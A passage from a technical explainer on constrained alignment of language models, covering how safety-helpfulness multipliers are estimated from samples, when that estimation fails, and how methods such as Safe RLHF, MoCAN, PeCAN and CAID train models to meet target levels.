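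The experiment with four professions may be a harder case. The targets were 40 per cent of biographies about science, 40 per cent about art, 10 per cent about business and 10 per cent about sport. These add up to 100 per cent, so if no biography counted towards two professions, the model would have to stop writing the biographies that belonged to none of the four, which were originally about 58 per cent of the total. The request would then be at the edge of the feasible region, where no finite multipliers could reach it, even though each target looks moderate. Biographies that counted towards two professions would make the targets easier to meet, but the paper doesn't report how many did.

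The formula describes the policy that meets the targets, but a network still has to learn to produce it and may fall short of the targets. Khalifa and colleagues trained a model towards a target of 50 per cent women, and it reached 35.6 per cent according to their text and 36.7 per cent according to their table.

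## How are the weights estimated from samples, and when does that fail?

In the toy case, the multiplier comes from an exact sum over three answers. A real language model has too many possible answers to list, so developers estimate the sum from a sample. This works because the dual function contains only averages under the reference model, which already exists. A developer samples answers from the reference model, scores each one on every reward, and uses the stored scores to search for the multipliers. The same scores work for any target levels and any β, so the developer needs new ones only when the reference model, a reward model or the kind of prompt changes.

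### Reweighting a sample

The search needs the average reward under the tilted policy, but the sample comes from the reference model. *Importance sampling* corrects for this by giving more weight to the answers that the tilted policy would give more often. The right weight for an answer is the ratio of its two probabilities, which is *e*^(*s*/β) divided by the normaliser *Z*_λ(*x*), where *s* is the answer's total score. Since the normaliser is unknown, the *self-normalised* version of the method divides by the sum of the sampled weights instead. With *K* answers *y*₁, …, *y*_K to a prompt, the estimate for reward *j* is

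$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}_{\pi_\lambda}[r_j] = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, r_j(x,y_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k}, \qquad w_k = e^{s(x,y_k)/\beta}.$$

Suppose that ten draws for the toy prompt give A six times, B three times and C once. With β at 1, the estimated odds of a safe answer are (3*e*^(1+λ) + *e*^λ) / (6*e*²), or about 0.206*e*^λ. A safety floor of 0.8 corresponds to odds of 4, which gives an estimated λ of 2.96. The true value is 2.68, and a policy with λ at 2.96 would have a safety of 0.84. If the draws had instead given A four times, B four times and C twice, the estimate would have been 2.22 and the safety only 0.72. For a different floor, the developer replaces the 4 with the new odds and solves again using the same ten answers.

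*A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* uses this method to find the multipliers for its biographies. The algorithm draws one large batch of texts from the original model and writes the weighted average of each feature as a function of λ. It then adjusts λ by gradient descent on the squared distance between the averages and their targets, until the two are close. This distance is zero at the same λ as the slope of the dual function, but it is less convenient to minimise than the dual function because it may not be convex. Its gradient is the gap between the averages and their targets multiplied by the covariance of the features, so it is close to zero when λ is so large that nearly all the weight falls on texts with the feature.

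Khalifa and colleagues stop searching for weights when the squared distance between the estimated average and the target falls below 0.01. With a single target, that allows the average to be off by 0.1, so a search for 50 per cent women could stop at 40 per cent. This may account for some of the shortfall in their trained model, which reached about 36 per cent. A tighter tolerance would have taken very little extra computation, since they already had the texts and their features.

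### Many prompts, several answers each

The biography model has no prompts, so all its texts share one normaliser. A model that answers questions has a separate normaliser for each prompt, and the dual function averages their logarithms. Estimating the dual function for such a model therefore involves two sample sizes, the number of prompts *N* and the number of answers per prompt *K*.

Huang and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from a safety dataset and drew 128 answers to each from a 7-billion-parameter model, which makes 128,000 answers to score for helpfulness and safety. For a trial value of λ, they compute the weights within each prompt so that they sum to one, take the weighted average of each constrained reward, and average the results over prompts:

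$$\frac{\partial \hat D}{\partial \lambda_j} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \hat p_{ik}(\lambda)\, r_j(x_i,y_{ik}) \;-\; b_j, \qquad \hat p_{ik}(\lambda) = \frac{w_{ik}}{\sum_{l} w_{il}}.$$

This is the sample estimate of the achieved level minus the target. The floors are margins over the reference model, so the method also needs that model's average safety, which is the unweighted mean of the same scores. Each step of the search then only reweights stored numbers, whereas an earlier method retrains the language model for each new value of λ.

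*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* uses a very similar procedure for a single ceiling on harmfulness. Its method, LARA, bisects an interval from 0 to an upper end Λ, at each step comparing the weighted average harmfulness of the sampled answers with the ceiling. Bisection works on the estimated dual function because it is convex, like the true one.

The calibration used 2,000 prompts with 20 answers each, from two models of about 3 billion parameters. For Llama-3.2-3B, the ceiling was −4 and λ came to 0.6. For Qwen-2.5-3B, the ceiling was 0.8 and λ came to 2.0. The ceilings differ because the Llama model already had a low average cost before alignment, so a ceiling of 0.8 would not have constrained it.

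### Too few answers per prompt

Noise from the choice of prompts averages out as *N* grows. The error from having only *K* answers to each prompt does not, because it tends to push every prompt's estimate in the same direction. The logarithm curves downwards, so the average logarithm of a noisy estimate is lower than the logarithm of the true value. For large *K*, the gap is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\beta\ln\hat Z_\lambda\big]-\beta\ln Z_\lambda \;\approx\; -\frac{\beta}{2K}\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\Big(\frac{\pi_\lambda}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big)^{2}\right]-1\right).$$

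The bracket is zero when the tilted policy equals the reference model and grows as the two move apart. When the floor is demanding, a larger λ usually takes the policy further from the reference. The estimated dual function is then too low by an amount that increases with λ, so the multiplier that minimizes it is too large.

The toy case shows how strong this can be. The table assumes unlimited prompts identical to the toy prompt, with a floor of 0.8 and β = 1, so only *K* causes error.

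| Answers per prompt | Estimated λ | Safety that this λ gives |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.85 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 2.85 | 0.83 |
| 20 | 2.76 | 0.81 |
| 128 | 2.69 | 0.80 |
| Exact value | 2.68 | 0.80 |

With three answers per prompt, an eighth of the batches contain only A. Their estimated safety is zero at any λ, so the search has to raise λ until the other batches are almost entirely safe. With two answers per prompt, a quarter of the batches contain only A, so the estimated safety can't exceed 0.75 and the floor of 0.8 looks infeasible. More prompts would not help in either case.

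Huang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they varied the size of their sample. With 128 answers per prompt, λ stabilized at around 600 prompts for reasonably large margins. With 1,000 prompts but fewer than about 100 answers to each, λ was overestimated, especially for demanding margins. They advise developers to worry more about the number of answers per prompt than the number of prompts.

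They describe the error as conservative, since a larger multiplier means a safer model. The error did raise the multiplier in their experiments, but it can also lower it. With a floor of 0.4 in the toy case, the exact λ is 0.89 and ten answers per prompt give about 0.86, which leaves safety slightly below the floor. Maximising helpfulness alone would lower safety to 0.22, well below the reference average of 0.5, so here the multiplier pulls the policy back towards the reference model. The error in the dual function then shrinks as λ grows, which moves the minimum to a smaller λ. A developer who sets a floor only to stop safety from deteriorating therefore cannot rely on the error being conservative.

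LARA's 20 answers per prompt are far fewer than 100, but the threshold depends on the model, the rewards and β, so Huang's figure may not carry over. Calibrating with 20 answers also causes no systematic error if the system itself draws 20 answers to each prompt and returns one at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights. For any number of answers *K*, the expected reward of such a system equals the expected value of the *K*-sample estimate. The estimate is systematically off only for the full tilted policy, which is equivalent to drawing infinitely many answers. This fits the paper's advice that a system which picks the best of several answers should draw at least as many as the calibration did.

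### What the finite-sample theorem guarantees

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* proves a bound on the error in the estimated multiplier. It assumes that rewards lie between −*R* and *R* and costs between −*C* and *C*, that the best multiplier λ\* lies strictly inside the search interval, and that the dual function has a curvature of at least μ everywhere on it. If the sample is large enough for the bound to fit within the interval on both sides of λ\*, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

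$$|\hat\lambda-\lambda^*| \;\le\; \frac{1}{\mu}\left(2C\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2(N+1)/\delta)}{N}}+\frac{C^2\Lambda}{\beta N}+B_K\right),$$

where

$$B_K=\frac{C}{\sqrt K}\left(\kappa+\frac{\kappa^2}{2}\right), \qquad \kappa=e^{2(R+\Lambda C)/\beta}.$$

The terms with *N* come from the limited number of prompts, and *B*_K comes from the limited number of answers sampled for each prompt. Both *N* and *K* must grow for the error to approach zero.

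The bound is little help in choosing *K*. If *R*, *C* and β all equal 1 and the search interval runs from 0 to 2, then κ is *e*⁶, about 403, and *B*_K is about 82,000 divided by the square root of *K*. Reducing *B*_K to 0.1 would require around 7 × 10¹¹ answers to every prompt. With the 20 answers used in the experiments, *B*_K would be about 18,000, but the error in the average cost, which it bounds, cannot exceed 2 when costs lie between −1 and 1. Some average costs in the experiments were below −4.5, so *C* must be larger than 4.5, which makes the bound even weaker unless β is large. The terms for prompts are much more reasonable. With 2,000 prompts and 95 per cent confidence, they add up to about 0.21 before the division by μ.

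The bound is so loose because the proof assumes the worst case at every step. κ is the ratio of the largest possible weight to the smallest, and the proof covers the case where the sampled answers have the smallest weight while others have the largest. Because κ is squared, the constant in *B*_K grows like *e*^(4(*R*+Λ*C*)/β), and the number of answers needed for a given accuracy grows like the square of that constant. The proof also bounds the typical size of each prompt's error, which falls in proportion to 1/√*K*. Averaging over many prompts leaves only the systematic part of the error, which falls roughly in proportion to 1/*K*.

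In the toy case, the interval must extend beyond 2.68. If its upper end is 3 and *R* is 2, the maximum helpfulness score, the theorem requires about 6 × 10¹⁸ answers per prompt to bring *B*_K down to 0.1. Yet with ten answers per prompt, the systematic error in safety is only about 0.02. The theorem therefore shows that the procedure converges, but developers still have to find a workable sample size by experiment.

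### Effective sample size

A better guide to how many answers a developer needs is how evenly the weights are spread. If one answer out of 1,000 carries nearly all the weight, the estimate is hardly better than a single draw. The *effective sample size* is the number of equally weighted answers that would be about as informative:

$$K_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_k w_k\right)^2}{\sum_k w_k^2}, \qquad \frac{K_{\mathrm{eff}}}{K}\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{1}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[(\pi_\lambda/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})^2\big]}\quad\text{as } K \text{ grows}.$$

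The average in the denominator also determines the bias in the dual function. In the toy case with a floor of 0.8, the ratio is 0.63, so 1,000 draws give an effective sample size of 630. The toy case is easy in this respect because half of the reference model's answers are already safe.

When 7.4 per cent of biographies are about women and the target is 50 per cent, 10,000 texts have an effective sample size of about 2,700. If every text must have a feature, the ratio of effective to actual sample size equals the feature's original frequency. In one experiment by Khalifa and colleagues, 1.2 per cent of the biographies were about scientists, so the effective sample size of 10,000 texts is 120 for a model that writes only about scientists. If half of the texts must also be about women, and women are as rare among the scientists as overall, it falls to about 33.

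The results of that experiment and three similar ones follow the same order. Each experiment required all the biographies to be about one profession and half of them to be about women.

| Profession | Share before | Share after training | Share of women after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 17.5% | 92.9% | 31.9% |
| Art | 11.4% | 88.6% | 36.6% |
| Business | 10.1% | 82.4% | 37.7% |
| Science | 1.2% | 74.7% | 28.8% |

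The rarer the profession was at the start, the further the trained model fell short of 100 per cent. Some of the shortfall must come from training rather than from the multipliers, because training also relies on samples in which the required texts are rare. With only four professions, the evidence is suggestive at best.

For large *K*, the effective sample size of *K* answers is at most *K* times *e*^(−KL), where KL is the KL divergence of the tilted policy from the reference model. This limit holds because the logarithm of the average in the denominator is never less than that divergence. At a divergence of 5, 1,000 answers have an effective sample size of no more than seven. At a divergence of 10, a developer would need at least 22,000 answers for an effective sample size of one. Calibration therefore takes few answers when a target requires a modest change to the model, but the number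 needed rises exponentially with the size of the change.

The same ratio limits how far errors in the reward model can affect the achieved level. In the stability analysis by Huang and colleagues, ε is the root-mean-square error of the safety model when it predicts the difference in safety between two answers from the reference model. Their bound on the resulting shortfall in safety can be rewritten as

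$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt2}\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{K}{K_{\mathrm{eff}}}}\right),$$

with *K*_eff/*K* at its large-sample value. If the effective sample size is 27 per cent of the sample, as with the target for women, the shortfall is at most about 2ε. At 1 per cent, it may be nearly 8ε. A larger sample does nothing to reduce this, because the error lies in the scores. The safety model has simply had less testing on the kinds of answer that the new policy prefers.

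### Levels that no sampled answer reaches

A weighted average of scores cannot exceed the highest score. So if no sampled answer reaches the target level, no multiplier will raise the estimate to that level, and the search for one ends at the top of its interval.

Suppose only one answer in a thousand has some feature, and the user wants it in half of the answers. The odds must rise by a factor of 999, so the exact multiplier λ is ln 999, or about 6.91. In 37 per cent of samples of 1,000 answers, none has the feature, and the target looks infeasible. In another 37 per cent, exactly one answer has it, and the estimate happens to be right. In 18 per cent, two answers have it, so the feature seems twice as common as it is, and the estimated λ of 6.21 would put it in only a third of the answers. In the remaining 8 per cent, three or more answers have it, and the true share would be 25 per cent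 or less. To keep the typical error in the feature's estimated frequency to about a tenth of its true value, the developer would need around 100 answers with the feature, and thus about 100,000 sampled answers.

The effective sample size does not detect the worst of these failures. When no sampled answer has the feature, λ multiplies every weight by the same factor, and the formula returns the full 1,000. Although a low value reliably indicates a problem, a high one means only that the sampled answers have similar weights, so it is worth also counting how many of them meet the target.

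A sweep of cost ceilings in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* shows how the multiplier λ behaves near the limit of what the sampled answers allow. As the ceiling for the Llama model fell from −4 to −4.25 and then −4.5, λ rose from 0.605 to 1.662 and then 17.373. At −5 there was no solution. The paper attributes this to the base model, but the 20 answers per prompt may be part of the reason. However large λ becomes, the calibration cannot bring the average cost below the average of the lowest-cost answer in each batch of 20. A larger batch would contain lower-cost answers, so the same model might meet a ceiling of −5, and might need a λ well below 17 for −4.5. The limit still applies, however, to a system that only ever chooses among 20 answers.

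### Remedies

Developers can reduce the systematic error by drawing more answers per prompt. If λ changes noticeably when they use only half of the answers to each prompt, *K* is too small. Because the error is roughly proportional to 1/*K*, they can also remove most of it by doubling the estimate from all the answers and subtracting the estimate from half of them. In the toy case, ten answers per prompt give 2.85 and twenty give 2.76, so the corrected estimate is 2 × 2.76 − 2.85 = 2.67, close to the exact 2.68. The correction fails when the answers that matter are missing from the sample.

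Drawing the answers from somewhere else can help with missing answers. Importance sampling works with any *proposal distribution* *q* that gives some probability to every answer the tilted policy can give. The weight only needs an extra factor:

$$w(x,y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}\; e^{s(x,y)/\beta}.$$

If a proposal raises the frequency of a feature from one in 1,000 to one in ten, a sample of 1,000 answers will contain about 100 with the feature instead of about one. The extra factor then corrects for this higher frequency. The best proposal would be the tilted policy itself, which makes all the weights equal, but a developer who could already sample from it would not need λ.

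Khalifa and colleagues move their sampling closer to the target distribution in stages during training. They first draw texts from the original model. Periodically, they test whether the partly trained model is closer to the target, as measured by KL divergence, than the model they are sampling from. If it is, they sample from it instead. Training converged more slowly when they removed this step. They didn't use the technique to find λ, but it should work for that too. A developer could find λ for a modest floor, train or steer the model to meet that floor, and then use samples from that model to find λ for a higher one.

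This gives up some of the advantage of calibrating before any training. It can also give a few answers enormous weights, because the probability of a long answer is the product of its token probabilities, and small differences between the proposal and the reference model compound over its length. The test that decides when to switch proposals also relies on weighted samples, so it can miss the same rare texts.

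A developer can also accept the uncertainty and choose a cautious multiplier. LARA does this by *bootstrapping*. It draws many new calibration sets from the original set, each the same size as the original and sampled with replacement, and solves for λ on each. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* reports that doing this for 10,000 sets took about two minutes. LARA then uses the 97.5th percentile of the resulting multipliers.

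The caution presumably sacrifices some helpfulness for extra safety. For ceilings between −3.5 and −4.25, the measured average cost was 0.13 to 0.14 below the ceiling. At −3.5, the Llama model met the ceiling with no penalty, yet the procedure gave a multiplier of 0.066. The high percentile may explain only part of the margin, because the experiment measured the cost of the best of 20 answers, and choosing answers this way only approximates the tilted policy.

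The paper suggests bootstrapping to protect against a mismatch between the calibration prompts and those the model will meet in use, but notes that it has no theoretical analysis of the procedure. I expect bootstrapping to protect against random variation in which prompts were sampled much better than against a mismatch. With the earlier mix of half harmless and half risky prompts, an overall floor of 0.8 gave a λ of 1.70. If the calibration set has 2,000 such prompts, the share of risky ones varies a little between bootstrapped sets, which brings the 97.5th percentile of λ to about 1.77. If users then send only risky prompts, meeting the floor requires a λ of 2.68. Resampling the old prompts cannot reveal that new ones will be riskier. It also cannot add answers that were never drawn, so it does not correct for a small *K*.

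### Estimating the whole trade-off

The same weighted averages can show, before any training, how much a given change to the model can raise the reward. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* uses them to draw the frontier between reward and KL divergence for a single reward. Each value of β gives one tilted policy, and no other policy gets a higher reward at the same divergence. Sweeping β from large to small therefore traces the whole frontier.

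The paper starts from an exact formula for the gain in reward:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r] = \beta\Big(D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\beta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\beta)\Big).$$

The formula follows from the definition of the tilted policy. The log of the ratio π_β/π_ref is *r*/β − ln *Z*. Averaging this under π_β gives the first divergence, and averaging its negative under π_ref gives the second. When they are added, ln *Z* cancels, leaving the gain in reward divided by β. In the toy case with helpfulness as the only reward and β at 1, the divergences are 0.19 and 0.25, and helpfulness rises by their sum, 0.44, from 1.30 to 1.74. Earlier work bounded the gain by a multiple of the square root of the first divergence, under an assumption about how the rewards are distributed. The new formula holds without this assumption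 and gives the exact gain.

The formula involves the aligned policy, which does not exist yet. The paper therefore rewrites the gain as a covariance under the reference model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[r']-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r'] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left(r',\;\frac{e^{r/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[e^{r/\beta}]}\right).$$

Here *r* is the reward that shapes the policy and *r*′ is any reward used to judge it. The sample estimate of the rise in *r*′ is its self-normalised average minus its plain average. The formula also works for several targets at once. If *r* is helpfulness plus λ times safety and *r*′ is safety alone, it gives the rise in safety at that λ. In the toy case, this rise is 0.3 when λ is 2.68. The same samples also give an estimate of the divergence, which is the weighted average of *r*/β minus the log of the average weight.

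The reference model was a fine-tuned Pythia model with 1 billion parameters for summarizing Reddit posts, and Zephyr, with 7 billion parameters, for giving safe answers to provocative prompts. The frontier was estimated from 10,000 answers per prompt, with values of β from 0.01 to 10. The estimated gain typically settled with fewer than 1,000 answers per prompt, and according to the paper, 1,000 are enough for the frontier too. Convergence was slower at small β, where a few high-scoring answers receive most of the weight.

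In the paper's tests on both tasks, *best-of-N*, which draws *N* answers and returns the highest-scoring one, came close to the frontier for *N* from 1 to 10,000. GRPO and the older reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO stayed well below it at every divergence tested, even in the best run from an extensive search over training settings. A developer who computes a target level from samples may therefore find that training does not reach it at the predicted divergence.

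At high divergence, some of the agreement between best-of-N and the estimated optimum is built into the method. When β is 0.01, an answer that scores 0.1 more than another gets 22,000 times its weight. The weighted average score is then close to that of the best of the 10,000 answers, which is the answer best-of-N returns when *N* is 10,000. At lower divergences many answers share the weight, so agreement there is better evidence that best-of-N is close to optimal.

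The number of samples also limits how far the estimated curve can extend. With *n* answers, the estimated divergence cannot exceed ln *n*, the value it takes when one answer has all the weight. This limit is 9.2 for 10,000 answers, 6.9 for 1,000 and 3.0 for 20. The true frontier may continue beyond it, to rewards that no sampled answer achieved. A developer can read the divergence that a target level requires off the curve, as the paper suggests, if that divergence is well below ln *n*.

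## How is a model trained to meet the levels?

A multiplier calculated from samples is the right weight for the ideal tilted policy, but a network trained to behave like that policy may end up at a different reward level. Training methods differ mainly in when they set the multiplier. Some fix it before training, some adjust it continually during training, and some correct it after measuring the level the trained network reached.

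### Adjusting the multiplier during training

Most later work starts from Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023. As Du, Kong and Srikant describe in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025), Safe RLHF first fits a reward model to comparisons of helpfulness and a cost model to comparisons of harmfulness. The reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO then trains the language model to maximise the reward minus λ times the cost, with the usual KL penalty. The multiplier λ changes as training goes on. With a ceiling of zero on the average cost, the update is

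$$\lambda \;\leftarrow\; \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c(x,y)]\big),$$

where *c* is the cost and η is a step size. If the model's answers are too harmful on average, λ rises, and if they are safer than the ceiling requires, λ falls. Researchers call this a *primal-dual* method, because it updates the policy (the primal variable) and the multiplier (the dual variable) together.

The update to λ approximates the slope of the dual function. The true slope depends on the best policy for the current λ, but Safe RLHF uses the policy as trained so far. If λ changes faster than the policy can respond, both may oscillate. Suppose the model is too harmful, so λ rises. λ keeps rising during the many steps the model takes to become safer. By the time the cost falls to the ceiling, λ is too high, and the model goes on becoming safer than the user asked. λ then falls, but the model again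 responds late, and the cost rises above the ceiling.

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* illustrates this with a much simpler problem, in which one player picks *u* to maximise *uv* and another picks *v* to minimise it. The solution is *u* = *v* = 0. If both players take gradient steps of size α at the same time, then

$$u_{t+1}=u_t+\alpha v_t, \qquad v_{t+1}=v_t-\alpha u_t,$$

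and the squared distance from the solution grows by a factor of 1 + α² at every step. With α at 0.1, the players are 1.64 times as far away after 100 steps as at the start. Theorems for such methods usually guarantee only that the average over all the steps converges. This is little comfort to a developer who deploys the last model.

The example exaggerates the danger for language models, because it has nothing like the KL penalty, which damps the oscillation. The paper's second example does include one. A model chooses between two answers and may give the more rewarding one at most 30 per cent of the time, which is also how often the reference model gives it. With β at 0.05 and both step sizes at 0.6, the ordinary updates failed to converge. But if one approximates the updates near the solution by linear ones, simultaneous updates spiral outwards only when

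$$\eta\,\pi(1-\pi) > \beta,$$

where π is the probability of the rewarding answer. At a probability of 0.3, this means a multiplier step above 0.24. With a smaller step, the ordinary updates settle. They also settle at the paper's own step sizes if each update of λ uses the policy that training has just produced instead of the previous one. So oscillation is a real risk, but in this case careful tuning would remove it.

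### Fixing the multiplier before training

Huang and colleagues instead calibrate λ first, as in the previous section, and then train the language model once with that λ. Their method for developers who have reward models is called MoCAN. The training could use PPO, but they chose *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, much like training a classifier.

DPO reads the formula for the tilted policy backwards. If a policy is optimal for some reward, the reward must equal β ln(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt. The developer can therefore substitute log-probabilities for rewards in the Bradley–Terry model and adjust the network until it predicts which answer wins each comparison:

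$$\min_{\theta}\; -\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\sigma\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_+\mid x)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_-\mid x)}\right)\right],$$

where *y*₊ is the winner, *y*₋ the loser and θ the network's parameters.

Human annotators have compared answers on helpfulness and on safety, but not on helpfulness plus λ times safety, so MoCAN generates these comparisons itself. For each pair of answers, it adds up the weighted scores from the reward models and draws the winner at random with the Bradley–Terry probability. In the toy case, at a λ of 2.68, the totals are 2 for A, 3.68 for B and 2.68 for C, so B beats A in 84 per cent of draws and C beats A in 66 per cent. The randomness matters because if the answer with the higher total always won, the network could keep lowering the loss by pushing the probabilities further apart, and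 it would overshoot the tilted policy.

Huang and colleagues tested whether the calibration predicts what training achieves. They used Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that can give unsafe answers, and PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a dataset of about 30,000 pairs of answers with separate judgements of helpfulness and safety. The reward models came from the Safe RLHF project. The targets ranged from 1.4 points below the reference model's average safety to 5.4 points above it. They trained a model for each target and measured its safety on test prompts.

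| λ | Predicted change in safety | 95% interval for the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.42 | −1.48 to −0.90 |
| 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.24 to 1.91 |
| 0.75 | 2.82 | 2.49 to 3.07 |
| 0.90 | 3.47 | 3.61 to 4.14 |
| 1.13 | 4.24 | 3.89 to 4.38 |
| 1.25 | 4.54 | 4.10 to 4.67 |
| 2.00 | 5.39 | 5.00 to 5.39 |

Six of the eight predictions fall within the interval, though the last is at its edge. In the other two cases, the model was safer than predicted. Judging by the midpoints of the intervals, no model fell short of its safety target by more than about 0.2 points. This is good accuracy for a calculation that doesn't use the trained model. However, the intervals come from resampling the evaluation and probably don't include the variation between training runs.

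Huang and colleagues show in a plot, without giving the numbers, that models with a larger λ were safer but less helpful. They also asked GPT-4 Turbo to compare each model's answers with those of the reference model. By this measure, MoCAN was the safest at any given level of helpfulness among the methods they tried, including the original Safe RLHF model.

A developer without reward models can use the second method, PeCAN, which needs only human comparisons. The developer first uses DPO to train one model for helpfulness and another for safety. Each model's reward is β times the log-ratio of its probability to the reference model's. In the toy case with β at 1, the safety model's log-ratio is 0.38 for B and C and −0.62 for A, a difference of 1, as in the original scores. Since the zero point is arbitrary, the user states the target as a margin over the reference model. The developer then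 calculates λ from these log-ratios and trains a third model on newly labelled comparisons.

PeCAN did slightly worse than MoCAN in the GPT-4 comparisons. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the first two models, whose log-ratios imperfectly predicted what annotators preferred. They did not check whether PeCAN met its safety targets, giving as their reason that it uses no safety model. Scoring its answers with MoCAN's safety model would still have been a useful test of whether annotators' comparisons alone are enough to meet a target level.

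Training a model with either method took about 15 hours on one mid-range graphics processor. Huang and colleagues compare this with 20 hours on a more powerful processor for an earlier constrained method, and estimate 40 to 60 hours for Safe RLHF, whose running time had not been published. The comparison is rough because the hardware and data differ, but primal-dual methods do extra work because they must generate new answers from the changing model to update λ.

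### When the network cannot reach the ideal policy

The one-shot calculation assumes that the network can represent the tilted policy. *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that a multiplier optimal over all possible policies may not be optimal for a particular network.

In the toy case, for example, suppose that the network cannot learn to write careful partial answers more often than it already does, so the probability of B stays at 0.3 and training can only move probability between A and C. With the calculated multiplier of 2.68, this network does best by giving A 39 per cent of the time, which yields a safety of only 0.61. Reaching 0.8 requires a multiplier of 3.83, and helpfulness then falls to 0.70 instead of 1.04 because the network has to replace unsafe answers with refusals.

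Zhang and colleagues therefore measure the trained network and correct λ. Their algorithm, CAID, repeats two steps:

1. Sample answers from the current network, compare their average safety with the target, and raise or lower λ in proportion to the difference.
2. Train the network to maximise the reward with the new λ.

In the restricted toy case, a network trained with a λ of 2.68 has a safety of 0.61, 0.19 below the target. With a step size of 5, the first correction raises λ to 3.64 and safety to 0.77, and the second raises safety to 0.79. The algorithm works regardless of why the network fell short, so it would also correct for an inaccurate calibration or training that stopped too early.

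Like Safe RLHF, CAID measures the model and adjusts λ, but it trains the network for the current λ before each adjustment. In theory, the network is fully trained each time, and λ then follows the slope of a convex function, so it converges if the steps are chosen suitably. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues approximated this with only one pass through the data per round. They also started from the one-shot λ, which is sensible because in the original toy case, starting from zero with a step size of 1, safety would still be only 0.64 after five corrections.

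### What the parametrisation gap guarantees

Zhang and colleagues describe the limits of a network by a single number ν, the *parametrisation gap*. For any policy whatsoever, some setting of the network's parameters must come within ν of it on every prompt, both in the total difference between the probabilities and in the KL divergence from the reference model. They then bound how far the constrained scores of a trained network can be from those of the ideal policy. For a network trained with the one-shot multiplier λ\*, the bound is

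$$\sqrt{2L\,\big(M+\beta+M\lVert\lambda^*\rVert_1\big)\,\nu},$$

where *M* is the largest size of any score, *L* the largest curvature of the dual function, and ‖λ\*‖₁ the sum of the multipliers. For a network trained with the multiplier that is optimal for the network itself, λ_p, it is

$$2\sqrt{\Big(L+\frac{L^2}{\mu}\Big)\big(M+\beta+M\lVert\lambda_p\rVert_1\big)\,\nu},$$

where μ is the curvature at the one-shot solution. Both bounds shrink to zero with the gap, which is the main theoretical result. A large network that can imitate almost any policy will end up close to the ideal one with either method.

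The bounds do not show that the iterative method is better. Since μ cannot exceed *L*, the iterative bound is at least twice the one-shot bound when the multipliers are similar, because both bounds limit the distance from the ideal policy and the one-shot multiplier is the ideal policy's own. The case for iterating rests instead on whether the network meets the target. If the dual function has a slope at the multiplier that is best for the network, that slope is zero and the network meets the target exactly. But a network's dual function can have a kink there, where the slope does not exist. Training then has several equally good solutions, some below the target and some above it, and no choice of multiplier singles out one that meets it.

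The bounds are also too loose to predict how far a particular model will miss its targets. If the scores lie between −1 and 1, β is 0.1 and the multiplier is 1, then *L* can be as large as 10. Even with a gap of 0.01, the one-shot bound would be 0.65, which is hardly informative for a target of 0.8. The bound scales with the square root of the gap, so halving the bound requires a gap a quarter as large. Nobody knows the gap for a real language model, and its definition is demanding because the network must be able to imitate even policies that no developer would want.

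### Results with one and two targets

The experiments are stronger evidence for iterating. Zhang and colleagues used the same model, dataset and reward models as Huang and colleagues, with targets of 3 to 9 points of improvement in safety. Both methods made the same number of passes through the training data, but the iterative method also had to generate 38,400 answers per round, 64 for each of 600 prompts.

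In the paper's plots, the iterative method came closer to every target than the one-shot method, which tended to fall short of the lower targets and exceed the higher ones. The iterative models were also more helpful at the same level of safety. With a target of 5 points, they gave fewer answers with safety scores below −20, so the average did not improve only because safe answers became safer.

The one-shot errors are in the opposite direction from those in the earlier experiment, where the models slightly exceeded most of the low targets and, judging by the midpoints of the intervals, fell 0.1 to 0.2 points short of the three highest. The two papers share several authors and almost the whole set-up, so the size and direction of the error seem to depend on details of training. A developer therefore couldn't reliably correct for the error in advance and should measure the trained model instead.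 Limits of the network may explain part of the error, but neither experiment separates their effect from that of imperfect training.

Zhang and colleagues also tested two constraints at once, the only such test among these training experiments. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, then set targets for harmlessness and humour while maximising helpfulness. Across 14 pairs of targets, the achieved levels were generally close to the targets. The table shows how much helpfulness changed relative to the reference model for eight of the pairs.

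| Harmlessness target | Humour target | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | +1.11 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | +0.99 |
| 0.30 | 1.20 | +0.84 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | +0.78 |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | +0.61 |
| 0.70 | 0.25 | +0.60 |
| 0.95 | 0.55 | +0.27 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.02 |

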